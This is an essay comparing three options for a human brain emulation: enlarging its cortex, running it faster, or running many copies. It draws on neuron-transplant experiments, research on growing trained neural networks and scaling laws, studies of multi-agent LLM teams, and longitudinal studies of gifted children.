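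In 2000, Constance Scharff and colleagues killed HVC neurons in adult zebra finches. When they killed a type of neuron that the brain normally replaces, some birds sang worse for a while and then recovered to varying degrees as new neurons arrived.

So a learned skill can survive the replacement of many of the cells that produce it. But a bird sings its song thousands of times and can correct mistakes by listening to itself. A person practices language just as constantly, but rarely recalls a particular conversation from twenty years ago. If enlargement damaged an emulation's memories, the rarely used ones would probably suffer most, and the person would be least likely to notice their loss.

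### Transplants into the cortex

The adult mouse cortex doesn't normally receive newborn neurons, but it can use them. In *Transplanted embryonic neurons integrate into adult neocortical circuits*, Falkner, Grade and colleagues (2016) killed some upper-layer neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice. About a week later they injected neurons from mouse embryos into the gap. Within four weeks most of the new cells looked like mature neurons. They received signals from about 20 brain regions, all of which normally project to the visual cortex.

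The new neurons took longer to learn than to grow. The researchers showed the mice moving stripes and recorded which directions made each new neuron respond. At five weeks, many responded to a broad range of directions, and the directions they responded to most strongly kept changing. They took about ten weeks to become as selective and stable as ordinary neurons. Their first connections seem to have been partly random and then refined by experience. The researchers did not test whether the mice saw better.

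The type of neuron matters too. In *Area-Specific Reestablishment of Damaged Circuits in the Adult Cerebral Cortex*, neurons with a visual cortex identity rebuilt pathways in damaged visual cortex but failed to integrate in motor cortex. An operator who copied neurons from one area into another might have a similar problem if the emulation included the molecular signals that guide new connections.

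All these mice had lost neurons before new ones were added. *Brain injury environment critically influences the connectivity of transplanted neurons* (Grade, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) compared transplants in wounded visual cortex with transplants in intact cortex. The study used a modified rabies virus that crosses one synapse backwards and labels the cells that send signals to a transplanted neuron. The virus labels only some of these cells, so the difference between wounded and intact cortex is more informative than the count in either.

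| Neurons in adult mouse visual cortex | Labelled local inputs per neuron |
|---|---|
| The mouse's own | 22.5 |
| Transplanted into a wound, after 1 month | 30.6 |
| Transplanted into a wound, after 3 months | 10.9 |
| Transplanted into intact cortex, after 1 month | 3.9 |

In the intact cortex, the new neurons survived and matured but received only about a sixth of the normal local input. Inflammation without a wound hardly helped. The researchers think later improvement is unlikely but can't rule it out. The review *Neuronal Replacement in Stem Cell Therapy for Stroke* is more favorable, reporting that neurons transplanted into intact animals send axons to the right places and respond normally to sensory stimuli. Both findings could be true, since a neuron can respond correctly with few inputs.

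The healthy adult cortex may resist new connections partly because they could disrupt what it has learned. If so, unconnected neurons inserted into a faithful emulation might not wire themselves in, and operators would probably have to install many of the connections themselves.

Younger brains are more receptive to added neurons. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (2022), Revah, Gore and colleagues transplanted organoids grown from human cells into the touch area of the brain in rats three to seven days old. The tissue grew ninefold in three months. When the researchers moved the rats' whiskers, 54% of the human neurons they could identify fired more.

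The researchers also made the human neurons respond to blue light and gave the rats water for licking while the light was on. After 15 days, 89% of the rats had learned to lick at the right time, so the rat brains could use signals from the human tissue. But the tissue had no proper layers and few inhibitory cells, and it fired in synchronised bursts. They found no memory problems in the rats and reported no improvement.

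### Repair and enlargement

Most researchers who transplant neurons want to repair damage. Jean Hébert, one of the best-known, has argued for replacing an ageing cortex piece by piece, slowly enough for its functions to move into the new tissue. His laboratory has filled gaps in the visual cortex of mice with a mixture of cells and supporting material. *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue* reports that the grafts showed almost no activity after two weeks, fired regularly after five, and had rhythms similar to those of intact cortex after nine.

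Hébert now runs FRONT, a US government programme to regrow cortex lost to stroke, injury or disease. HHS announced it in *ARPA-H Launches Program to Restore Brain Function and Return Patients to Independence* (2025). ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* names Sophrosyne Biosciences as leader of the five-year project, which will use stem cells made from adult cells. The programme will measure whether the new tissue has normal layers, connects to the healthy tissue around it and restores lost abilities.

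BioTechniques' *Stroke stem cell therapy reveals how neurons navigate the nervous system* describes a January 2026 study in which human neurons restored function in mice after strokes. Success in stroke patients would show that an adult human brain can learn to use new cortex. But cortex added to a healthy brain would not replace a lost area. A patient who regains speech recovers an ability the brain once had, and the surviving areas have already learned to work with a speech area.

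No one appears to have shown that extra cortical neurons make a healthy adult animal better at anything. The closest evidence comes from the mice that distinguished similar boxes sooner, but their new neurons were in the hippocampus, where mice add neurons anyway, and helped with only one kind of task. *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation* reports that mice with human tissue startled more at a sound they had learned to fear, but this could mean that they were more afraid rather than that they remembered better. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues found that mice learned faster with transplanted human cells, but these were glia, not neurons, and the mice received them as newborns.

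The prediction of steady gains therefore has no direct support for an enlarged adult brain. The prediction of disordered cognition has slightly more support, because extra neurons sometimes weaken memories, but none of the animals became generally confused.

### What operators could do that surgeons can't

A surgeon who adds neurons to a patient's brain has only that one patient and can't remove the cells once they have grown in. Operators of an emulation could instead enlarge a copy and leave the original alone. They could also run a second copy without extra neurons, to separate the effects of enlargement from ordinary forgetting. Suppose both copies answer 1,000 questions about the person's past after a year, and the unenlarged copy has forgotten 50 answers while the enlarged one has forgotten 80. The difference of 30 is nearly three times the standard error of about 11, so it is unlikely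 to be due to chance alone. The copies would presumably be people too, so a failed test could harm someone even if the original was safe.

Reversal is easy if the operators have saved the emulation's state, but the restored person would lose everything learned since the save. Removing only the new neurons would keep the experiences stored in the original ones, but the original synapses would stay altered and anything stored in the new neurons would be lost. With either method, the person loses more if the enlargement has seemed to go well for a long time before it is reversed.

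Operators could also choose every connection. They could start the new neurons' outputs near zero strength, as with a blank area. This resembles some methods for enlarging artificial networks. If old memories began to fade as the outputs grew stronger, the operators could stop.

Finally, operators could limit how far each old synapse moves from its saved value, for example to 5%. Limiting only the speed of change wouldn't be enough, because a synapse that weakens by 0.1% a day still loses about 30% of its strength in a year. The old neurons could still learn to use the new ones through the synapses between them. But a person with such a limit might find it hard to change an old habit or revise a long-held belief, so the protection would need to be temporary or cover only some circuits.

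### How long new cortex would need to learn

The ten weeks that transplanted neurons needed in mice are probably a minimum. Those neurons were in a visual area, where they had examples to learn from whenever the mice were awake. An association area gets less direct guidance, and nobody knows how long an adult would take to train new neurons there.

Adding neurons in smaller batches would disturb the old circuits less each time but take longer. Doubling the cortex in 100 batches of 160 million neurons, with ten weeks for each to settle, would take about 19 years of the emulation's experience. Ten larger batches would take about two years. Operators could save some time by inserting neurons that were already mature, because human neurons develop slowly. Those that Revah and colleagues transplanted still resembled a late fetus's neurons in their gene activity after seven or eight months.

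Adult plasticity may not be enough, however long the operators wait. A useful comparison is the cochlear implant, which sends sound signals directly to the hearing nerve. Adults who became deaf after learning to speak usually understand speech much better within a year of receiving one, while people born deaf who first receive one as adults usually gain far less. An adult brain seems much better at returning to something it learned in childhood than at learning to use a completely new source of signals, and adding a blank area of cortex would be closer to giving it a new source.

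Operators might be able to make the adult cortex more plastic. *Precocious deposition of perineuronal nets on Parvalbumin inhibitory neurons* describes how transplanting young inhibitory neurons into the visual cortex of adult mice opens a new critical period, a time when experience reshapes the cortex as easily as in early life. Zheng, Salinas and colleagues (2021), in *Host interneurons mediate plasticity reactivated by embryonic inhibitory cell transplantation*, found that the effect works through the animal's own inhibitory neurons. The transplanted cells therefore change how the old circuits learn, which could help those circuits use new cortex but could also make the memories they store easier to alter. Operators who added young inhibitory neurons only to control excitation might reopen a critical period by accident.

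## What growing trained artificial networks shows

Nobody has enlarged a brain emulation, but AI researchers have been enlarging trained artificial networks for more than a decade. These networks consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and passes on a signal based on the result. The weights are the rough equivalent of synaptic strengths, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Large networks are expensive to train, so researchers sometimes train a small one first, enlarge it and then continue training. They have to add units without spoiling what the network has learned, and the operators of an adult emulation would face the same problem when adding neurons.

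### Copying a unit

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced function-preserving growth to deep learning. This method enlarges a network without changing its outputs when the growth happens. Suppose a unit in a middle layer has an output of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12 to the next unit. The method copies the unit with its incoming weights and halves the outgoing weight of both copies. Each copy then contributes 3 × 2 = 6, and the total is still 12. The copies have the same incoming weights, so their outputs are always equal and the total is preserved for every input.

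As with a duplicated cortical area, an exact copy adds nothing until something makes it differ from the original. Training changes an outgoing weight in proportion to the error and to the unit's output. If two copies each output 3 through a weight of 2, their total is 12. If the total should have been 11 and the step size is 0.01, both outgoing weights fall by 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03, to 1.97. The copies' incoming weights also change by equal amounts, so the copies stay identical however long training lasts. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive this result for whole copied layers in *SPARKLING* and call it a "symmetry lock".

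Chen and colleagues break the symmetry by adding a little noise to the copy's weights, which slightly changes the network's outputs. Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly keeps the outputs the same. With outgoing weights of 2.1 and 1.9, the total is still exactly 12, but training changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weight, so the copies become increasingly different. Yu and colleagues also keep the outputs the same, but train the new copies differently from the originals. Their program keeps a running record of recent changes to each weight, which influences the next change. They erase this record for the new copies only, and let those copies learn faster for a while.

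### Starting new parts at zero

The other method is to add units that at first have no effect. Each new unit has ordinary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. If its output is 5, it contributes 5 × 0 = 0. With the same error and step size as before, its outgoing weight changes by 0.01 × 1 × 5 = 0.05, so the unit starts to affect the network's output after one step. Its incoming weights start to change on the next step, because the outgoing weight is no longer zero.

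If the incoming weights are zero as well, the unit has no output and training can't change either set of weights. Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, notes that all-zero new layers can't be trained for this reason. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) combines the two methods in a vision network. Each new component copies the incoming weights of an existing one, so it already responds to something useful, but its outgoing weights start at zero.

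Most language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly combine information from different parts of a text. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, proved that a transformer can be widened without changing its output if the new positions in its internal signals carry only zeros. The weights applied to those positions can then have any value, because they are multiplied by zero. The equivalent in an emulation would be an added neuron that has working output connections but does not fire until its input connections strengthen.

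### Growing language models

Results with language models are good, but they depend on whether researchers count the training of the original small model. In *Scaling Smart* (2024), Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple doubled the width of existing models by copying, and the enlarged models reached the accuracy of models trained from scratch 2.2 to 4 times faster. They didn't count the training of the small models, which anyone can download. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) does count it, and compares eight ways of enlarging a model from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Repeating the whole stack of layers sped up training by 49%, but all four ways of widening the layers were 1% to 18% slower than training from scratch.

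Widening a layer is more like packing more neurons into existing cortical areas, while adding layers is more like adding new areas. The artificial results suggest that adding neurons to existing areas may be harder to benefit from than adding new areas, even though it seems safer. Yu and colleagues have since made widening work much better, but only by breaking the symmetry between copies.

Bu trained a single-layer network for 80% of the training steps, then expanded it to 60 layers and trained it for the remaining 20%. The final network was almost as good as one that had 60 layers from the start.

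Several recent projects used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only some of them for each word. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, doubled the layers of one such model and later doubled its experts. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 560-billion-parameter model that began with half as many layers. In that project's smaller trials, errors rose just after growth, then fell faster than in networks with random starting weights. *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025) describes a series of models, each grown from the one before.

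| Source | Enlargement | Training saved | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samragh and colleagues | 350 million–1 billion to 1.3–2.9 billion parameters | 55–75%, ignoring the small model's training | Better than from scratch |
| *Stacking Your Transformers* | To 7 billion, with four times the layers | About 35% | Equal |
| *Efficient Construction of Model Family* | 1 billion to 8 billion, in steps | About 25% for the whole series | Equal or better |
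| Bu | 0.27 billion to 7 billion | About 80% | Error within 0.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 billion to 35 billion to 70 billion | None; both had the same training after growth | Accuracy 10.6% higher |
| Yu and colleagues | 2.6 billion to between 5 and 10 billion | 20–35% | Slightly higher error, better test scores |

The savings come from doing part of the training on a smaller network. They aren't evidence that a grown network ends up more capable than one that was the same size from the start. Chen and colleagues enlarged an image-recognition network from about 30% of the standard size, and it reached the same final accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch. They concluded that a network's true size governs the accuracy it can reach.

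Enlargement by itself adds only capacity. When Samragh and colleagues doubled a model's width, its weight matrices at first contained no more independent patterns than the small model's. After further training, they contained about as many as those of a model trained from scratch. An emulation enlarged in this way would at first be exactly as clever as before, and any gain would have to come from later learning.

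### Where growth fails

Growing a network by plain copying often gives disappointing results. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, networks that grew by copying, without breaking the symmetry, had lower average test scores than networks trained from scratch in two of three comparisons and tied in the third. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a very small language model in several ways. Exact copying was best after 16 training steps. After 128 steps, a version whose added half started inactive was better, but only if the training involved no randomness. So how faithfully a method preserved the original network didn't reliably predict which method would do best later.

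Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, found that beyond a certain amount of growth, starting from scratch is at least as efficient as enlarging a trained network. Doubling the number of parameters gave the most reliable benefit. With larger increases, the old network makes up less of the new one and contributes less. Repeated doublings may avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues doubled the same component twice in one training run, and the second doubling also worked.

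The amount of earlier training matters as well, and this is probably the finding with the most bearing on an adult emulation. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in which they trained a model, then either enlarged it or gave it new material. They fitted the results with

L = E + A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

where L is the final error, D₁ is the amount of training before the change and D₂ the amount after it. More early training gives the model a better start, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so later training helps less. For example, if the exponent went from −0.2 to −0.1, each doubling of later training would remove 7% of the reducible error instead of 13%. In one comparison, a model grown from half a billion to a billion parameters was ahead at first, but one trained from scratch eventually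 overtook it.

Wang and colleagues gave every enlarged model the same amount of further training and found that models trained for longer before growth ended up performing better. Those grown after 8,000 steps reached 42% accuracy, and those grown after 88,000 steps reached 49%. This can be consistent with the previous finding, because a well-trained network can start far ahead and still improve slowly. When Wang and colleagues instead fixed the total amount of training, models that grew very late did worse than models trained from scratch. They advise using at least roughly as much computation after growth as before it. For a forty-year-old emulation, that would suggest decades of further experience.

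*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a model from 1.78 billion to about 119 billion parameters in four stages. In several cases, a mistake in the growth step broke something the network depended on, but training still seemed normal. Such failures are hard to notice, which is another reason to keep testing an emulation long after enlarging it.

### What extra size is worth

Scaling laws estimate how much the added capacity is worth. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted their errors with

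L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of words or word pieces in its training. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text.

The fitted values of a and b are about 0.34 and 0.28. Doubling N multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, which reduces that term by about a fifth and does not change the third. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion words, the fit gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters lowers this to 1.92. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 1.85 without more training data.

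That fit is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed part of the data and found errors in the original estimates. They estimated a at about 0.35 and b at about 0.37. With these values, doubling N has almost the same effect as before, but the data term for the same model is less than half as large. The exponents also depend on the text and the type of model. The general form has been more reliable, and Mallik and colleagues found that it closely fits models whose size they had doubled.

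The returns diminish when measured by loss, because each doubling removes a fifth of a term that keeps shrinking. But loss isn't the same as intelligence, and a small improvement in predicting text can go with a large improvement in solving problems. If ability rose by the same amount each time the size term fell by a fifth, the gains would be steady. Scaling laws therefore can't show which of the two predictions for an emulation is correct, but they are evidence against the idea that size itself causes disordered cognition, at least in artificial networks.

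A network can also be too small for its training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports that models with up to 410 million parameters began to get worse late in a long training run. Enlarging a network should help most in such cases. It is unknown whether an adult human brain is similarly limited by its size.

### How far the analogy holds

Halving the outgoing weights works exactly only if signals add up smoothly. Biological neurons fire at a threshold, and their synapses often fail to release chemicals when a pulse arrives. Suppose a synapse works half the time, and delivers 10 units when it does, to a neuron that fires at 8. The neuron fires for half of the pulses. If two independent synapses that deliver 5 units each replace it, the average input is the same, but the neuron reaches 8 only when both work, which happens a quarter of the time. Operators could make the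 two synapses succeed or fail together at first, then gradually make them independent.

Cortical circuits are also full of loops, where a slight mismatch after growth could build up. In a typical language model, signals pass through each layer once for each word, which limits this buildup. A loop that amplified a mismatch by 1% on every pass would double it after 70 passes, or in under two seconds at 40 passes a second, though inhibition might damp it instead. Shravan's models contain loops that carry information forward through a text, and he kept their design the same at every stage. This is some evidence that networks with loops can grow, but his loops are much simpler than those in the cortex.

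The way brains learn is a more serious difference. In an artificial network, the training program calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and changes it accordingly. Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method that the enlarged network starts at its old level of performance, so every step that reduces the error is a real improvement. A synapse changes without any calculation of its share of the error. It responds mainly to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to chemicals such as dopamine, which reach many synapses at once and signal success only roughly. A new neuron whose outputs start at zero could still form connections this way, but they would strengthen because the neurons fired together, whether or not this helped the person think.

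Local learning may make it easier for copied neurons to become different. Fumarola, Hein and Miller (2021), in *Mechanisms for spontaneous symmetry breaking in developing visual cortex*, studied how neurons that start out alike come to respond to lines at different angles. In their theory, this happens because connections from the same input cell compete with each other. If copied neurons in an emulation competed in this way, small random differences between them might grow on their own. The theory is about a developing visual cortex, however, and does not cover duplicated neurons in an adult one.

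People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. Suppose someone has heard and read a billion words, and count each of the brain's 80 trillion synapses as a parameter. With the 2022 constants, the size term would be about 0.008 and the data term about 1.2, so doubling the synapses would lower the loss by less than 0.002 and doubling the experience would lower it by about 0.2. These constants can't be right for brains, because people learn language from far fewer words than the formula would require, and they also learn from sight, touch and action. But if experience limits human thinking more than synapses do, an enlarged emulation might gain little until it had learned much more.

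Finally, AI developers judge a grown network by its average performance and don't need to preserve a personality. Two networks with the same average can behave differently. If each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly but they miss different ones, they give different answers to 20. Developers can also discard most of the old network. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters. Only 5.69 billion came from its predecessor, and nearly all the rest started at random values.

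Function-preserving growth guarantees the same outputs only at the moment of enlargement. Samragh and colleagues found that early in the training that followed, their enlarged models lost some of their previous learning. Enough further training made up for the loss, but a person whose childhood memories faded would not get them back by learning other things. Some of the most effective methods preserve even less. Mallik and colleagues got their best results by shrinking every old weight to 40% of its value and adding noise throughout, which helped the new units take part in learning. Shrinking an emulation's weights and adding noise in this way would probably destroy the person.

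Other methods disturb the existing network less. *Growing Transformers* (2025) describes a network that grew from 4 layers to 16, four at a time, with the old layers frozen while the new ones learned. The models in *Efficient Construction of Model Family* also made more similar predictions across sizes than models trained separately, so a grown network can keep some resemblance to its predecessor. But making similar predictions about text is much less than having the same memories, loyalties and sense of humour, and nobody has tested whether a network can keep anything like those while it learns to use twice as many units.

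## One larger emulation, a faster one or many copies

The computing power that runs an emulation with twice the cortex could instead run the original at twice the speed, or two copies of it. Once one emulation works, copying it and speeding it up need little further neuroscience. Adding cortex is therefore worthwhile only if it brings something that copies and speed don't.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways to surpass human thinking, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller minds working together, and it is best at tasks they can split up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Speeding up an emulation is a step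 towards the speed form, copying it is a step towards the collective form, and enlarging its cortex, if that works, is a step towards the quality form.

### What the same computing buys

A simple model of the cost is

computing per second = k × S × v

where S is the number of synapses, v is the emulation's speed relative to a living brain, and k is the computing that one synapse needs for each second of experience. Doubling v doubles the cost, and so does adding a second copy. Doubling the cortex costs at most about as much, provided that each neuron keeps its usual number of synapses, because the rest of the brain stays the same size. If each neuron instead connects to the same share of the others, the number of cortical synapses quadruples.

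| Change | Computing | Memory | Needed before it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | 2 times | 2 times | Nothing more |
| Twice the speed | 2 times | Unchanged | Fast enough hardware |
| Twice the cortex, same synapses per neuron | Up to 2 times | Up to 2 times | Design, testing and perhaps years of learning |
| Twice the cortex, same share of possible connections | Up to 4 times | Up to 4 times | Design, testing and perhaps years of learning |

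The model leaves out hardware latency, which limits the speed of any emulation, the cost of sending messages between processors, and the time an enlarged emulation would need to learn. If it needed ten years of experience to make use of its new neurons, those years could cost as much as running an ordinary emulation for up to 20. But its operators would pay for that training only once, since they could copy the trained emulation. After that, each copy would only have to be worth more than two ordinary emulations.

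### Dividing the work

Amdahl's law gives the most that a group of workers can gain by sharing a task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, write it as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the task that workers can divide and s is the number of workers. Suppose a task takes one emulation ten hours, of which two hours are steps that have to follow one another. Ten copies need those two hours plus a tenth of the other eight, or 2.8 hours in all, so they finish 3.6 times sooner. One emulation at ten times the speed finishes in an hour. Even unlimited copies would need two hours, which a single emulation could match at five times the speed. The total computing is the same for the fast emulation and the ten copies, if the operators pause nine of the copies during the sequential steps.

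Speed has the same limitation when a task involves waiting for the outside world. If two of the ten hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction, an emulation running ten times faster also needs 2.8 hours. Copies can at least start several reactions at once. Speed therefore seems better suited to mathematics, and copies to laboratory work.

People use extra workers to do more tasks as well as to finish one task sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calls this the counterpoint to Amdahl's law and credits it to John Gustafson. Ten copies of a doctor could see ten times as many patients, because treating one patient doesn't depend on having finished treating another.

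The economist Robin Hanson based his forecast in *The Age of Em* (2016) on copying. He expects employers to copy the few hundred most productive people until their copies do most of the world's work, and competition to push wages down towards the cost of the hardware. An employer could train one emulation for years and then make a thousand copies that already have the skill. Some copies would exist for only a few hours, to do a single job. He expects the economy to grow extremely fast even though the emulations keep human minds, so if he is right, emulations could change the world without anyone enlarging a cortex.

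*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents running emulated AI safety researchers faster, instead of trying to make them more productive, as a way to help them keep up with AI. The reading group's guide suggests that a fast individual can do almost anything a comparable group can, because it doesn't have to divide the work or explain it to anyone. The guide makes an exception for the advantage a group gets from having members who know different things and approach problems differently. Copies of one person would mostly lack that advantage.

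### What teams of AI copies gain

No one can test teams of emulations yet, but researchers have tested teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps. Agents running the same model are roughly copies of one another. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming jobs. Compared with a single agent, the median speedup was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the jobs in advance and 0.88, a slowdown, when the agents chose their own. The agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the ones they depended on were ready. On sets where most jobs had to be done in sequence, teams with assigned jobs produced and read nearly six times as much text as a single agent, and their average speedup was 1.13.

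Communication grows quickly as workers are added, because the number of possible links between them rises as it does between neurons. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), software-building teams of about eight agents used the least text per agent.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same total computing, which is close to the choice between several copies and one faster emulation. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent 35%, because the team could look into filings and news at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the single agent scored 57% and the teams between 17% and 35%. Building a wall in the game takes three quick steps, and the teams wasted effort dividing them up.

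Much of the apparent advantage of teams comes from having several tries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer from one agent. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could also give several answers and take a vote. In one study, a single answer was right 67% of the time, a vote among five separate answers was right 75% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 72% of the time.

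Five separate answers from one model are much like the work of five copies that don't communicate, so copying did help. Discussion between the copies made their answers slightly worse on these questions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, explain why the gains run out. If the agents' answers have an average correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth only

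N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent thinkers, and no number of copies is worth more than two. In their experiments, 30 debating copies of a small model gave about as much variety as 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. On open-ended maths problems, copies that revised their answers without seeing each other's did better, at about six. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Operators with money for 16 emulations might therefore do better to scan a second person than to make more copies of the first.

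Emulated people may do better than these results suggest. Most of the models tested were well behind the best models of late 2026, and the agents worked together only briefly. Copies of a person could spend years in different jobs, learn different things and become a more varied team.

### Tasks that neither copies nor speed can do

A thousand chimpanzees would not prove a theorem, and neither would one chimpanzee thinking a thousand times faster. If some ideas are as far beyond humans as theorems are beyond chimpanzees, faster or more numerous emulations won't reach them directly. Bostrom thinks they could still reach them indirectly, by eventually designing a better mind.

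Such ideas are hard to identify, but they might include solutions to problems with too many parts to consider at once. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people who were used to reading data to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. They managed three variables well and four with difficulty, but did no better than chance with five. Copying an emulation or running it faster would not raise this limit.

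Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to keep all the parts of a problem in one mind. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that one agent knows about the problem, and M the messages it sends to others. The messages are made from C, so they can't carry more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

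Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A group that works from summaries can at best equal one mind that has all the information. In the experiments, questions required several linked facts, and a single agent and a team had equal budgets for reasoning. The single agent did as well as the best team or better, except at the smallest budget.

The argument holds only if the single mind can use all the information it has. Tran and Kiela point out that a team may do better when a single agent loses track of a long or confusing text. A person with a desk full of notes often has the same problem, and a larger cortex might help if it let the person use more of the notes at once. Nobody knows whether it would. The limit of about four variables could come from the way human attention works, and an enlarged emulation would start with the same kind of attention.

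Writing on paper also extends what an ordinary mind can do. With enough paper, a patient person could in principle work through every calculation in a larger brain by hand. But a doubled cortex has about 160 trillion synapses. If each carried one signal a second, and the person worked out signals at the same rate of one a second, working through one second of the larger brain's thought would take five million years. At a million times normal speed, it would still take five years. Paper and speed can therefore make up for a smaller brain only on problems with much shorter solutions, which probably include many of the problems people care about.

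### What higher ability is worth

Enlarging an emulation might make it better at the kinds of thinking it already does, even if it added no new ones. The best evidence on the value of very high ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children since the 1970s. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) tracked 320 who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before they were 13. Ten years later, the participants were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate. Makel et al. (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, found a similar pattern in 259 equally able children from another programme. By age 40, 37% of this group had doctorates and 9% held patents.

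Good universities and ambitious parents could explain part of this. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* therefore took 1,586 people who had been in the top 1% and compared those with the same level of degree. Those with higher maths scores at 13 were still more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication decades later. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) conclude from 50 years of such studies that there is no threshold above which more ability stops mattering.

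Patent rates allow a rough comparison between enlarging an emulation and copying it. In one analysis of people in the top 1% of ability, 13.2% of the top quarter held patents, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter. On a normal curve, the typical members of those quarters are about 10 IQ points apart, so a 10-point difference went with 2.75 times the chance of holding a patent. A second copy would at best double the expected number of patent holders. Crude forecasts of the gain from doubling the cortex range from about 5 IQ points to 45. If the gain were at least 10 points, and if ability itself caused the difference in patents, enlargement would be the better use of resources for producing inventions. Both conditions are uncertain. Abler children may also be more interested in science, and adding neurons wouldn't create that interest.

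The work of the most able people could also matter far more than a count of patents suggests. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites an estimate that about 100 scientists saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as penicillin and the measles vaccine. The estimate credits these scientists with all the lives their discoveries saved, although someone else would often have made the same discovery a few years later.

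A commenter on the reading group's guide argues that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. But a list of significant advances includes only a limited number from each period, so the count per scientist would fall as the number of scientists grew, whatever they achieved. Another commenter, who worked on the material graphene, replies that the easy discoveries run out. The first experiments on graphene were simple, but within a few years a publishable one was extremely hard. He seems right to doubt that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace. Copies of an emulation would still be useful, though each might add less than the last.

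Groups can sometimes do better than their best member. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues had students work out a code in which letters stood for digits. Groups of three, four or five beat the best of the same number of students working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two. But in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues report that AI teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the researchers told them who it was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. An enlarged emulation that had to work in a committee of ordinary copies might lose much of its advantage in the same way.

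### Different risks

Copying an emulation or speeding it up doesn't change its wiring. If the original thinks clearly, a copy will too, at least at first, and so will a faster version if every part speeds up together. Adding neurons changes the circuits that hold the person's memories and values, so it could damage those memories and values even if the original emulation worked well.

Running an emulation faster creates its own problems. At 100 times normal speed, it would live through a century in a year, and the longest human life so far lasted 122 years. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they gain experience, so that even emulations would eventually have to retire. A fast emulation could also be lonely. If a friend outside takes ten seconds to answer a question, the emulation waits about 17 minutes, so it would need company at its own speed. Faults in the model would also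 build up faster. A small error in how synapses change might take ten years of experience to alter someone's personality, but the operators would see the change in about five weeks.

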